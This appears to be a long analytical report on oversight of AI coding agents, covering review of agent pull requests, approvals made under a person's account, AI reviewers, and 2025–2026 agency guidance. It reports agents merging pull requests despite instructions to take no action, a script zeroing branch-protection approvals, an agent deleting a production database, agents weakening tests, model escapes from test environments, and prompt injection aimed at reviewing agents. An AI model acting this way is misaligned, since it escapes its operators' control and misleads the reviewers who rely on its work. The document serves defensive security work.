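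Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a recorded review on 71% of agents' pull requests. Of those, 58% had reviews only from AI systems, 34% from both AI systems and people, and 8% only from people. So about 30% of agents' pull requests had a recorded human review, although maintainers may read a change without recording a review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the account that submitted the change also merged it in 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6% of people's. Some of those accounts belonged to developers who may well have read the agent's code, but a second person didn't have to read it before it was merged.

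Much of this research draws on AIDev, a dataset that contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that projects generally accept agents' changes less often than people's. *VeeReview* cites a study of proposed fixes that put the rejection rate at 46%. A rejection does not show that anybody read the change closely. Many rejected changes were duplicates, failed their tests or got no attention, and maintainers closed most of them without commenting on any line of code.

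Maintainers do seem to take more time over security. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related changes among 33,596 agent pull requests, nearly all from 2025. Of the pull requests they closed, projects merged 61.5% of the security-related ones and 77.3% of the others. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours for security-related changes and under seven minutes for the rest. Size explains much of the difference in merge rates, since the gap disappeared among changes with short or medium-length descriptions. The seven-minute figure may understate review time, because most of the sample came from OpenAI's Codex, whose users could have looked at the code before opening the pull request. Still, the booking company's time zone fix would not count as security-related, even if its new package contained malware.

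### What a revert rate misses

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise. Developers also didn't do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after merging AI-written changes. These findings are reasonable evidence that quality didn't collapse, but weak evidence about security.

Developers revert a change when they notice that it causes trouble. A missing access check causes no trouble for honest users, so it can stay in the product for months until an attacker or a researcher finds it. By then other code may depend on the change, and developers will probably patch it rather than remove it. If a malicious package steals a key while the pipeline runs, a revert doesn't undo the theft. He et al. caution that reverts miss defects and incidents, and that growing volume dilutes the revert rate.

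*Who Finishes the Job?* tracked 6,774 agent pull requests after they were merged and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for people's changes in the same repositories. The agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes. When they were merged, the changes that later needed fixing looked much like the others, so a reviewer would have had few clues. The study counts fixes of every kind, and most presumably had nothing to do with security. Singla and colleagues provide more direct evidence on security. They found that agents chose vulnerable package versions somewhat more often than people did, but this finding covers only dependencies.

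### An illustrative example: reviewing 100 changes a week

Take a team of ten developers who open 50 changes a week, about the rate per person at He and colleagues' company before the target. Assume that a careful review takes 30 minutes and that the team sets aside 25 hours a week for reviewing. Both numbers are invented. With *C* changes a week, *m* minutes per review and *H* hours available, the weekly shortfall in hours is

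*C* × *m* / 60 − *H*.

| Case | Changes per week | Minutes per review | Hours needed | Hours available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Output doubles | 100 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Output doubles and reviews take longer | 100 | 45 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Changes grow 3.1-fold, reviewers 1.5-fold | 155 | 30 | 77.5 | 37.5 | 40 |

Reviews could well take longer. The median pull request at the company grew from 35 lines to 61, and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code.

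When output doubles, the team can leave half the changes unread or spend 15 minutes on each. It could also raise each developer's reviewing time from two and a half hours a week to five, which seems feasible if agents save each developer more than the extra two and a half hours on writing. So the shortfall is partly a choice at this scale, but not at the largest AI companies. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that it merges over 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 15,000 hours a day, the full-time work of nearly 1,900 people.

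### Who approved the change?

A company that reviews less needs to know which changes a person approved. Bashi AI, a London startup preparing for SOC 2, a common security audit, required somebody other than the author to approve each change to the main branch. Leaving aside routine dependency updates by a bot, all 263 merges between 3 and 16 October 2026 met the rule. But in 71 cases, the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead, and in at least 57 of those an agent had also helped to write the change. GitHub recorded these approvals as ordinary ones by Manji. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which.

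*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that an agent or other bot was the approver on only 0.24% of merged agent pull requests in public projects, and treats this as an upper bound on merges that agents authorised by themselves. The bound holds only if agents don't use people's accounts, because studies that count approvals by account would miss approvals made that way.

An agent with its own account leaves a separate audit trail, but this isn't enough, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. Manji therefore proposes listing only people in the code-owners file, which specifies whose approval a change needs. GitHub also bars developers from approving changes they asked its agent to make. This adds a second reviewer, whom a company with only one developer would have to find elsewhere.

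Labels on agent-written changes help reviewers and auditors, but developers often leave them off. At Bashi AI, 229 of 786 merged pull requests carried an explicit marker, and another 428 had no marker but almost certainly came from agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined code that sets up servers and networks, and found 27,842 "silent" agent pull requests and 10,779 disclosed ones. Projects merged 87.4% of the silent ones and 76.3% of the disclosed ones. After adjustment for size and other factors, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for silent changes than for people's changes in the same repositories, and about 10 points lower for disclosed ones. Reviewers may be stricter with labelled work, which would give developers a reason to hide the agent's part, but the disclosed changes may also have been worse.

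A protected branch accepts a change only when it meets conditions such as a required approval and a passing test. This works as long as agents can't change the conditions. Manji's account could change them, and on 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August, an agent with instructions to research and take no action had merged two pull requests. Manji recommends letting only people change the protection settings. Main Branch reports that GitHub now also lets administrators limit who can dismiss a blocking review, which anyone with write access could previously do.

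The company also has to decide what a person's sign-off means. OWASP wants every AI-written change to have a named human owner and an approval that shows the developer has reviewed and understood it. One engineer at Bashi AI described a looser practice, in which agents read the code and drafted the review, and the engineer checked their findings and decided whether to post it. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub treats a conditional approval like any other, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix.

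### What AI reviewers can take over

At these volumes, few teams could meet ANSSI and the BSI's 2024 request that developers check and understand every change. Even some people who build the models have stopped trying. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

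AI review is a strong candidate to fill part of the gap, since the realistic alternative is often approval without comment. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a human-confirmed bug. The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, at about $3 a review. A model released about five months earlier identified it 47.7% of the time. The sample was chosen so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs they had missed, so people and agent together would have caught about 82% of the sample.

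These results support adding an AI reviewer more than they support removing the human one. On two large private codebases, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge from outside the diff. The agents also did worse on large changes. The benchmark covers bugs in general rather than security flaws, and it doesn't count false alarms. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI reviews neither saved experts time nor helped them find more serious problems. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, projects adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower share than of human reviewers' suggestions.

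Some of the agents in Yang and colleagues' tests trusted misleading descriptions and code comments, although nobody had written them to deceive an AI. An attacker who steers the coding agent through prompt injection could also make it add text to the pull request to deceive the reviewing agent. OWASP accordingly tells companies to treat one agent's output as untrusted input for the next, and not to accept AI approval as a substitute for human review.

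GitHub now allows that substitution. On 27 August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot could automatically review changes by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option to count Copilot's approval toward the number a repository requires, which is off by default. The booking company could reasonably use this option for documentation or the wording of a web page, but it should keep human approval for changes to the pipeline, dependencies, logins and customer data, where a missed flaw could do much more damage than an ordinary bug.

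Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test whether people still understand the code they approve. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, development of that work would stop. The audits were designed for companies building the most advanced AI, but a small firm could adapt them. At the booking company, a colleague could ask the developer why the time zone fix works and why it needed a new package.

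## Agency guidance on AI agents in general, 2025–2026

Companies that let coding agents work unattended no longer have to adapt advice written for assistants. In May 2026 the Five Eyes agencies published guidance on agents, and in October three American agencies added practices for dealing with agents that go beyond their instructions. Both documents cover agents in general, so software teams still have to work out how to apply them to commands, text from strangers, packages and pull requests.

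### The joint agent guidance

The broader of the two is the joint agent guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) cyber security centre wrote it with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is meant for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and focuses on agents built around language models.

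The agencies arranged more than 100 recommended practices into chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. They use "developer" to mean someone who builds agents. The booking company's developer, who gives an agent bugs to fix, counts as an operator, so the chapters on deployment and operation apply to the company. The agencies suggest that operators consult the design and development chapters when choosing a product.

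ASD and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also advise organisations to ask whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. They are cautious partly because they consider the standards immature and think that gaps in current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

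The agencies tell organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than create a separate security discipline for them, because agents run on ordinary computers and networks.

### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario. None of the scenarios is about programming, but every group has a counterpart among coding agents:

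| Risk group | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario | A counterpart in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments | PocketOS's agent found a token for managing domains that could also delete a database |
| Design and configuration | Old permissions stay in force, and weak separation lets a break-in spread | A support-ticket agent relies on cached permissions after an attacker compromises one of its components | A rule allowing `make test` runs whatever the agent has since written into the Makefile |
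| Behaviour | An agent takes a shortcut, misreads its task or obeys a malicious request | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because a user asks it to | An agent gets failing tests to pass by weakening them |
| Structure | Errors and hostile instructions spread between connected agents and tools | Planning, retrieval and execution agents accept each other's false output and select a malicious tool | A reviewing agent trusts a misleading description in a pull request |
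| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents approve payments or update records, and something goes wrong | Agents approve changes under a technical lead's account |

In the procurement scenario, an organisation gives an agent wide access to save time and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents begin to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions. The logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out the actions. A stranger's bug report could have the same effect at the booking company if the agent used the developer's login.

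Other passages come closer to software development. The agencies list tools and agents "dynamically loading new packages" among the risks from outside components. They also mention code execution as one kind of access to vary when evaluating an agent. An appendix on prerequisites refers readers to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and to SLSA, a framework for protecting software against tampering on its way to users, and recommends supply chain risk management for third-party dependencies. But the document never describes an agent fixing a bug, running a test suite or opening a pull request.

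Leaving coding out is reasonable in some respects, because general advice ages more slowly than advice about particular tools, and the agencies expect organisations to combine it with existing frameworks, several of which cover software development. A large company's security team could probably adapt the guidance to coding agents in a few days. But a small company like the one with the booking service often has no security team, and coding was already a common use of AI agents by then.

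### Commands and strangers' text

The agencies' advice is strongest on the commands an agent can run. They tell organisations to give each agent only the access its task requires, to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done, and to isolate agents so that a failure can't spread. They also say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, such as deleting critical records. Narrow access or a required approval would probably have saved PocketOS's database.

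The approval advice seems harder to apply in everyday development. The agencies' examples also include network egress, meaning traffic that leaves the system. A coding agent produces such traffic whenever it downloads a package or looks up an error message online. A team that took the example literally would have to approve a stream of harmless requests or cut the agent off from the network.

ASD and the other agencies don't discuss approval fatigue, although they acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would let a company reserve approval prompts for a few serious cases. Even a few prompts would stop an agent working overnight, but the agencies accept this, since they want agents to halt and refer uncertain cases to a person. For the booking company, that might mean another day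 with a time zone bug, which seems acceptable.

The agencies illustrate the risk of text from strangers with a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They recommend cleaning inputs, filtering for prompt injection and stating in the prompt which instructions take priority, but they claim only that input controls "can partially mitigate" the risks. They also want agents to consider how far to trust each source of data. This measure is weak on its own because it relies on the judgement of the model that the attacker is trying to deceive.

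The joint agent guidance, which Britain's NCSC helped write, omits David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Its nearest equivalent is separation of duties, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" and strict controls on what passes between them. The booking company could have one agent read the bug report and write a short description of the fault, then give only that description to the agent that edits code. An instruction from the report could still end up in the description, so a person or program would have to check it.

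### Packages and pull requests

The agencies warn about new packages but give no corresponding advice. They tell organisations to verify outside components, keep a registry of trusted ones, and restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions. These measures protect the agent's own components, but the time zone package becomes part of the booking service. The agent installs it with npm, which almost any company would put on its approved list.

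The same is true of the other supply chain measures. The agencies recommend a software bill of materials when an organisation buys an agent, but don't suggest using one to track what the agent adds to other software. They warn of "squatting", in which attackers publish malicious tools or agents under legitimate or similar names. They don't mention package hallucination, in which a model invents package names, although it gives attackers a closely related opportunity. Readers who don't already know about this problem, and so need the guidance more, may not see the connection.

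The agencies' most valuable advice for pull requests is to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and to use a trusted registry to tie that identity to the roles the agent may perform. If Bashi AI's agents had been set up this way, its technical lead would not have had to reconstruct which approvals came from a person. The agencies also recommend forbidding agents to change their own privileges. In a code repository, that ban has to cover the settings that protect the main branch.

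The agencies are more permissive than OWASP, which insists on human review, about who may approve an action. They recommend approval by several AI agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. A company could cite this to justify letting AI reviewers approve routine changes, which GitHub's Copilot can now do. This looks sensible for a spelling correction, but it is riskier when the reviewing agents run on the same model, since they may miss the same errors.

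The agencies don't mention CI pipelines. A manager who followed their advice could require human approval before each merge without knowing that the pipeline had already run the agent's code with access to the company's secrets.

The guidance addresses rollback in two ways. It recommends keeping versions of the agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well, which would help if a model update made the agent reckless. For the agent's actions, it briefly calls for "auditing and reversibility following task execution". Software teams can already use a repository's history to undo any edit to the code, but not what the agent did elsewhere.

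### Is production code a low-risk task?

In the introduction to the joint agent guidance, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but they don't define either term. Because this instruction is short and easy to quote, it may well end up in more company policies than the guidance's hundred-odd practices.

An agent that can write directly to production code doesn't qualify on any natural reading. The agencies' own criteria of impact, likelihood and reversibility give a fairly clear answer:

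- The impact can be large, because a flaw in the code reaches every customer as soon as the company deploys it.
- The likelihood that any one change does serious harm is probably low, but agents make a lot of changes.
- The company can withdraw bad code within minutes, though not the customer data that the code has exposed in the meantime.

The code itself may also be sensitive if it is confidential or reveals how the company protects its data. The agencies say separately that organisations should never give agents broad access to critical systems.

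Most companies would reply that their agents only propose changes. This is a better argument, since a proposal doesn't affect customers until somebody merges it. But it holds only if the company protects its main branch and keeps production credentials and pipeline secrets out of the agent's reach. If reviewers approve changes without reading them, the agent comes close to having write access.

A task's name is therefore a poor guide to its risk. An agent assigned to fix a time zone bug can usually also edit the login code in the same repository. The agencies foresee this problem in general terms and ask for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier activities by itself. The booking company could meet this request by requiring an extra reviewer for any change to logins, dependencies or the pipeline, whatever the agent's assignment.

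The agencies are less strict elsewhere in the document. In the conclusion, they recommend "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and in the chapter on deployment they describe a phased approach in which an agent gains access and autonomy as it proves itself. They seem to have meant low-risk work as a starting point, at least for organisations that keep evaluating their agents. An auditor who applied only the introduction would fail nearly every company that uses coding agents on its product, including many that would pass under the conclusion.

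The strict version will probably not change what software companies do, because they already use agents on the code they sell and most of them break the rule. It may even make them less inclined to read the rest of the guidance, where the advice on credentials and identity would help them.

### The gym-booking agent

ASD returned to the subject on 11 August 2026, a day after ABC News reported that an AI assistant had used an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. ASD (2026) used the case to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted.

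ASD's note repeats the advice on low-risk tasks and extends it to individuals. It recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, especially when the agent deals with outside services or other users. By this standard, an agent that opens pull requests on someone else's open-source project needs closer supervision than one that works in its owner's repository.

The note also has a passage for organisations that develop software. ASD warns that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities at speed and scale, and asks developers to scan their software, including with AI, and to authenticate users properly. The booking company has reason to take this seriously, since a customer's assistant could exploit its service next. But ASD discusses AI here only as something that attacks software or helps to check it, and doesn't raise the possibility that an agent wrote the vulnerable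 code.

### The October 2026 incident practices

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or thousands of similar escapes were possible. Security experts said the test environments had lacked technical controls and outside monitoring.

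The American response, in mid-October, was NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's preferred term for AI now. The agencies' definition of an "SI agent" covers a generative model with software that gives it tools and lets it act towards a goal, whatever its level of intelligence, so it includes the booking company's coding agent.

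The three agencies wrote primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. They said the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents.

The ten practices are voluntary and follow an incident from preparation and detection through response and recovery to reporting. The technical controls in the preparation stage are the most useful to a software team:

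- Limit network access, where possible with a strict allowlist, and send the permitted traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Use single-use infrastructure where possible, and confine communication between agents to the intended channels.
- Decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and build systems that enforce those decisions automatically.
- Build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly.
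- Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently.

These controls need much less adapting for coding agents than the May guidance does. The booking company could limit its agent's network access to the code host and a private package registry, which would block most routes for stolen data to leave and untrusted packages to enter. A cloud machine that the provider destroys after each task already counts as single-use infrastructure. Destroying it removes whatever a malicious package left on it, but doesn't recover any keys the package has already sent out.

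The last item is a change from 2024, when ANSSI and the BSI worried about tools that produced faulty code and people who trusted it too much. NIST, NSA and CISA now tell organisations to plan for an agent that actively finds the gaps in its restrictions, with no attacker involved. PocketOS's agent did something close to this.

Shutdown is harder to apply to an overnight run because a developer who wakes up to an alert will usually be too late, so it has to be mostly automatic. The company might end a run as soon as the agent requests a blocked address or opens a file of credentials. Some of these would be false alarms, and the company would lose a night's work. Under the recovery practice, organisations should then verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. For a small company, this could simply mean keeping the agent off until the developer has identified and revoked the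 credential it used.

Johnson reports that the agencies also want policies on when to take a model or a test offline, and want executives involved in decisions to pause or restart. The agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor an agent. Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates AI models, had told Congress earlier in October that the leading developers relied almost entirely on AI systems for monitoring in their test environments, because there was too much data for people to review. Developers who run Claude Code with its classifier and no sandbox also rely largely on an AI system to monitor the agent, though on a smaller scale.

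### When a hijacked agent doesn't count

The October practices apply to "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies classify actions resulting from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident.

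Coding cases come out as follows under this definition:

| Event | Who directed the action | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's agent deletes the production database | Nobody | Yes |
| An agent at Bashi AI merges two pull requests despite instructions to take no action | Nobody | Yes, if the merges count as significant |
| A hidden comment in a bug report leads an agent to leak its access token | An attacker | No |
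| Malware in the Nx package starts an AI tool and has it search for keys | An attacker | No |
| An agent invents a package name that an attacker has registered, and installs it | Nobody | Only if the install compromised one of the operator's limits |

The agencies would still class the events marked "no" as ordinary cybersecurity incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. A single event can be both, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's network without being instructed to.

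The distinction is useful to AI developers. If a model escapes by itself, the developer may have to retrain or withhold it. After a hijacking, the developer needs to find the attacker and close the route they used. Counting the two together would also make it harder to tell whether models were becoming better behaved.

This distinction is less useful to a software team during an incident. Suppose the booking company's developer finds one morning that the agent has posted a password in a public comment. The developer can't yet tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction. To find out, somebody has to examine the raw text of everything the agent read and a log of its tool calls. Until then, the company should take the same steps in either case: stop the agent, revoke the password, save the logs and look for other damage.

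A company that adopted the October definition in its own response plan could therefore lose time arguing about how to categorize an incident. Worse, its plan might cover agents that misbehave but omit those that outsiders manipulate, even though agencies have warned about prompt injection longer than any other danger. The company would do better to use one plan for both and determine the cause afterwards.

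The NSA's own announcement uses a looser definition. In a press release of 20 October, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impact that are "outside of the user's intent". A hijacked agent that leaks a user's password fits that description, since the user didn't intend the leak. The release's examples include data exfiltration and unsanctioned network activity, which are also common aims of prompt injection.

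The NSA's release also widened the audience by stating that the authoring agencies strongly encourage all organisations that use SI to adopt the practices. The booking company uses SI in this sense, so a manager who read the release would conclude that the practices were meant for the company. The document itself concerns training runs, copies of model weights and severity scores, though its technical controls are still worth the manager's time.

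### NIST's work on agent standards

NIST is the agency best placed to turn such principles into detailed requirements. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and it has also asked for public comment on how to secure the agents. Most of what it has produced since is preparatory.

A set of "control overlays" could eventually become the most forceful part of this guidance. NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. NIST has issued an annotated outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications and doesn't write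 code.

A coding agent would come under the overlay for single agents, or the one for groups of agents if it hands work to others. Auditors and public buyers can use specified controls more easily than general advice, because it is much easier to check whether a company has a particular control in place than whether it has approached agents carefully. An agent overlay would help a software team more if NIST's supplementary guidance addressed the use of command lines and code repositories.

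NIST has also addressed how agents should identify themselves. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued in August for a strong identity foundation for agents, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out design principles for such systems in October. This work bears directly on a code host's records of who wrote and who approved a change, but both pieces are blog posts and fall well short of a standard.

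NIST held a workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report and lists future work, including an update to the agency's general incident response guidelines. NIST also wants to clarify how model developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. The PocketOS case shows why this is needed, since Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS could each have made the deletion less likely, and each could blame the others.

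The latest publication is a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on it until 18 December. NIST intends the draft to give future standards and practice guides a common language, so it is of limited immediate use to developers. It could still help people who write security policies to distinguish, for example, a poisoned model from a poisoned bug report.

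None of these projects is about coding, and neither is CISA's newest advice. That advice, covered on 3 December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), tells organisations how to defend themselves against attackers who use AI. Developers who want government advice on the code an agent writes have to turn to the agencies' separate publications on secure software development.

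## Agency guidance on AI-written code, 2025–2026

On 26 October, six days after the NSA urged every organisation that uses SI to adopt the October practices, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026). It gives advice on AI-written code to people who use or oversee vibe coding in an organisation, including those in charge of IT architecture, compliance and data security.

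### Two meanings of "vibe coding"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding", which people now use for two quite different practices. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, defines it as developing software with AI tools and minimal human input. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's shared databases for borders, visas and asylum, completed its report *Generative AI in Software Development* in June 2026. The report similarly defines vibe coding as creating software in natural language without needing to interact with the code. Under either definition, a person can ship software without reading any of its code.

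The Canadian agency applies the term to any code that AI tools generate from plain-language instructions. It expects users to give the tool feedback, decide whether to approve its suggestions, and stay responsible for validating what it produces.

Because "vibe coding" has two meanings, a company policy that allows it and cites the Canadian guidance could be misread. The security team will have a supervised process in mind, while an employee who knows the term from the news may think they can skip the review.

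### Canada's hands-on process

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security defines an AI tool as software that "interacts with its environment and takes actions to achieve defined goals". This definition fits a coding agent quite well, and the Centre repeatedly calls the tool an agent. But it describes people working with the tool as they would with a coding assistant. It says vibe coding requires active human prompts, review and approval, and calls it "a hands-on cooperative process".

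In the agency's example, a user asks for a task dashboard that shows a team's completed and upcoming tasks, with a weekly timeline and filters for each person. The AI generates the code, which may contain errors or miss some of the requirements. The user reviews and tests the code and refines the prompt, which may take several rounds before the dashboard is ready to deploy.

A coding agent goes through similar rounds, but mostly by itself, as in the booking company's overnight run. More rounds don't necessarily make code safer. eu-LISA cites an experiment by Shukla and colleagues in which the number of vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of prompts meant to improve the code.

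The Canadian agency distinguishes one-shot prompts, which define a whole feature or application at once, from a series of prompts, which gives the user more opportunities to plan, test and validate. It recommends a series for tasks that need more planning and validation. The booking company's developer effectively used a one-shot prompt by assigning the bug report and leaving. The developer could follow the Canadian advice more closely by having the agent diagnose the fault and propose a plan before six o'clock, then correcting the plan before the agent works unattended. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single commands, so people seem to use this kind of checkpoint.

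The agency also warns that sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user, can lead the user to overlook a security flaw. It therefore recommends asking questions that don't suggest a preferred answer. A developer reviewing an unattended run the next morning will probably learn more by asking the agent "What could go wrong with this change?" than by asking "This is safe to merge, isn't it?"

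### How much oversight does a piece of code need?

The Canadian agency wants organisations to require more review, testing and approval as the risk of the code increases. Low-risk code includes prototypes and internal tools that use no sensitive data, while high-risk code includes authentication tools that handle secrets or personal information, or that support critical infrastructure.

This is more practical than the instruction in the joint agent guidance to use agents only for low-risk tasks, because it allows riskier work and specifies what organisations should add. A change to the booking service deserves more scrutiny than a prototype because the service holds customers' names and appointments, and a change to its login page deserves even more.

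But the code is only part of the risk from a coding agent, which can do damage during a routine job, as PocketOS's did. An agent building a throwaway prototype on a developer's laptop can find the same credentials as one rewriting the authentication code. A company that adopts the Canadian scale should therefore also rate its unattended runs by what the agent can access, and use the higher of the two ratings.

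The Canadian guidance covers packages, since the agency's list of cyber security risks includes supply chain integrity, code provenance and malware embedded in libraries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had dealt with agents separately in July, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), where it wrote that they can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Working out why bookings appear on the wrong day is neither repetitive nor especially well defined, so a company that assigns such work to an agent should read the July page as well as the advice on code.

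### The British government's rules for its own developers

*AI Insights*, which the UK Government updated on 18 December 2025, applies the ten principles of the government's AI playbook to coding assistants. The guidance is for government developers, but the government says private organisations can use it too.

These tools complete code as the developer types or answer questions in a chat window. By the time of the update, background agents from four large companies had been available for about seven months. Much of the text probably predates the agents, since the models it names include the 2021 Codex and GPT-4, and its adoption figure comes from a 2023 survey.

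The government advises developers to treat the assistant as a programmer who has perfect recall of programming languages but lacks experience and can't see the big picture. It calls the models "sophisticated text predictors" without inherent logical capabilities. That description already understated what the models could do. eu-LISA reports that most models resolved about 2% of the software problems in SWE-bench when the benchmark began, and that leading models have since reached about 77% on an improved version. A developer who relied on the government's description would underestimate how much an agent can do alone, and probably also how much damage it can cause.

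Some of the rules still suit agents well. The government says developers must never handle sensitive production data or secrets in a development environment, because an editor plug-in may send anything in the workspace to the AI provider. The rule also protects against an agent that uses what it finds, as PocketOS's did. The government adds that AI coding assistants may introduce unacceptable risks if a team develops, maintains and deploys its service from a single environment.

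Another useful rule is to check a tool's changelog, the list of updates in each new version, for changes in licences or privileges. This could alert a developer to a new agent mode. The government also tells developers to check whether beta features come with different terms, though its concern there is data collection.

The government is stricter about merging code than many companies are. At least one human colleague must review every change to the main branch, preferably with branch protection to enforce this. Copilot's approval, which GitHub can now count toward the required number of approvals, would not satisfy the rule. The government also asks for small commits to limit how much reviewers have to read. Small commits matter more with agents, which can produce large changes with little effort.

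The government tells developers to commit only code changes that they understand. Taken literally, this rule is broken by an agent running unattended, because the agent commits code to its branch before anyone has seen it. Under that reading, the rule is a milder version of ANSSI's ban on automatic commits. A department that wanted to use agents could argue that the rule is meant to protect the main branch, so reading the change before merging it is enough. The guidance doesn't settle the question, presumably because the government assumed that a person would make the commit.

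The advice on packages also suits agents poorly. The government warns that models may invent version numbers and that attackers could then publish malicious code under those numbers, so it tells developers to check versions against trusted sources. But on public registries such as npm, only a package's maintainers can normally publish new versions, so an invented version number is harder to exploit than an invented package name. An agent running unattended also installs the package before the developer checks it.

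The government sets no limits on what commands a coding tool may run and doesn't mention prompt injection. It comes closest to addressing agents in the CI pipeline when it warns developers not to let their code or build pipeline depend on a specific response from a model. That warning is about reliability, since the same prompt can produce different answers. A team could follow this advice by testing thoroughly and still let strangers' bug reports trigger an agent with access to the company's secrets.

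The government's case for allowing coding assistants also applies to agents. It fears that departments that ban or delay assistants will fall behind in productivity, make developers less happy and drive some to use the tools without permission. Unapproved use of an assistant can leak code, but an unapproved agent can also delete files or open a route into internal systems, so it is even more important for departments to offer an approved way to use agents.

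### The NCSC's case for vibe coding

Britain's NCSC has been more enthusiastic about the technology. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told the RSA security conference in San Francisco on 24 March 2026 that security professionals should "seize the disruptive vibe coding opportunity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

Horne's argument starts from the poor state of software that people write. According to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*, NCSC research found that the number of defects per line of code has stayed roughly constant while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. If both trends continue, the number of defects also doubles every 42 months. After *t* months it will have grown by a factor of

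2^(*t*/42),

which comes to about seven after ten years. To keep the total constant, developers would have to halve the defect rate every 42 months, and they haven't managed to reduce it much at all. Horne hopes that well-trained AI tools could write software that is secure by design.

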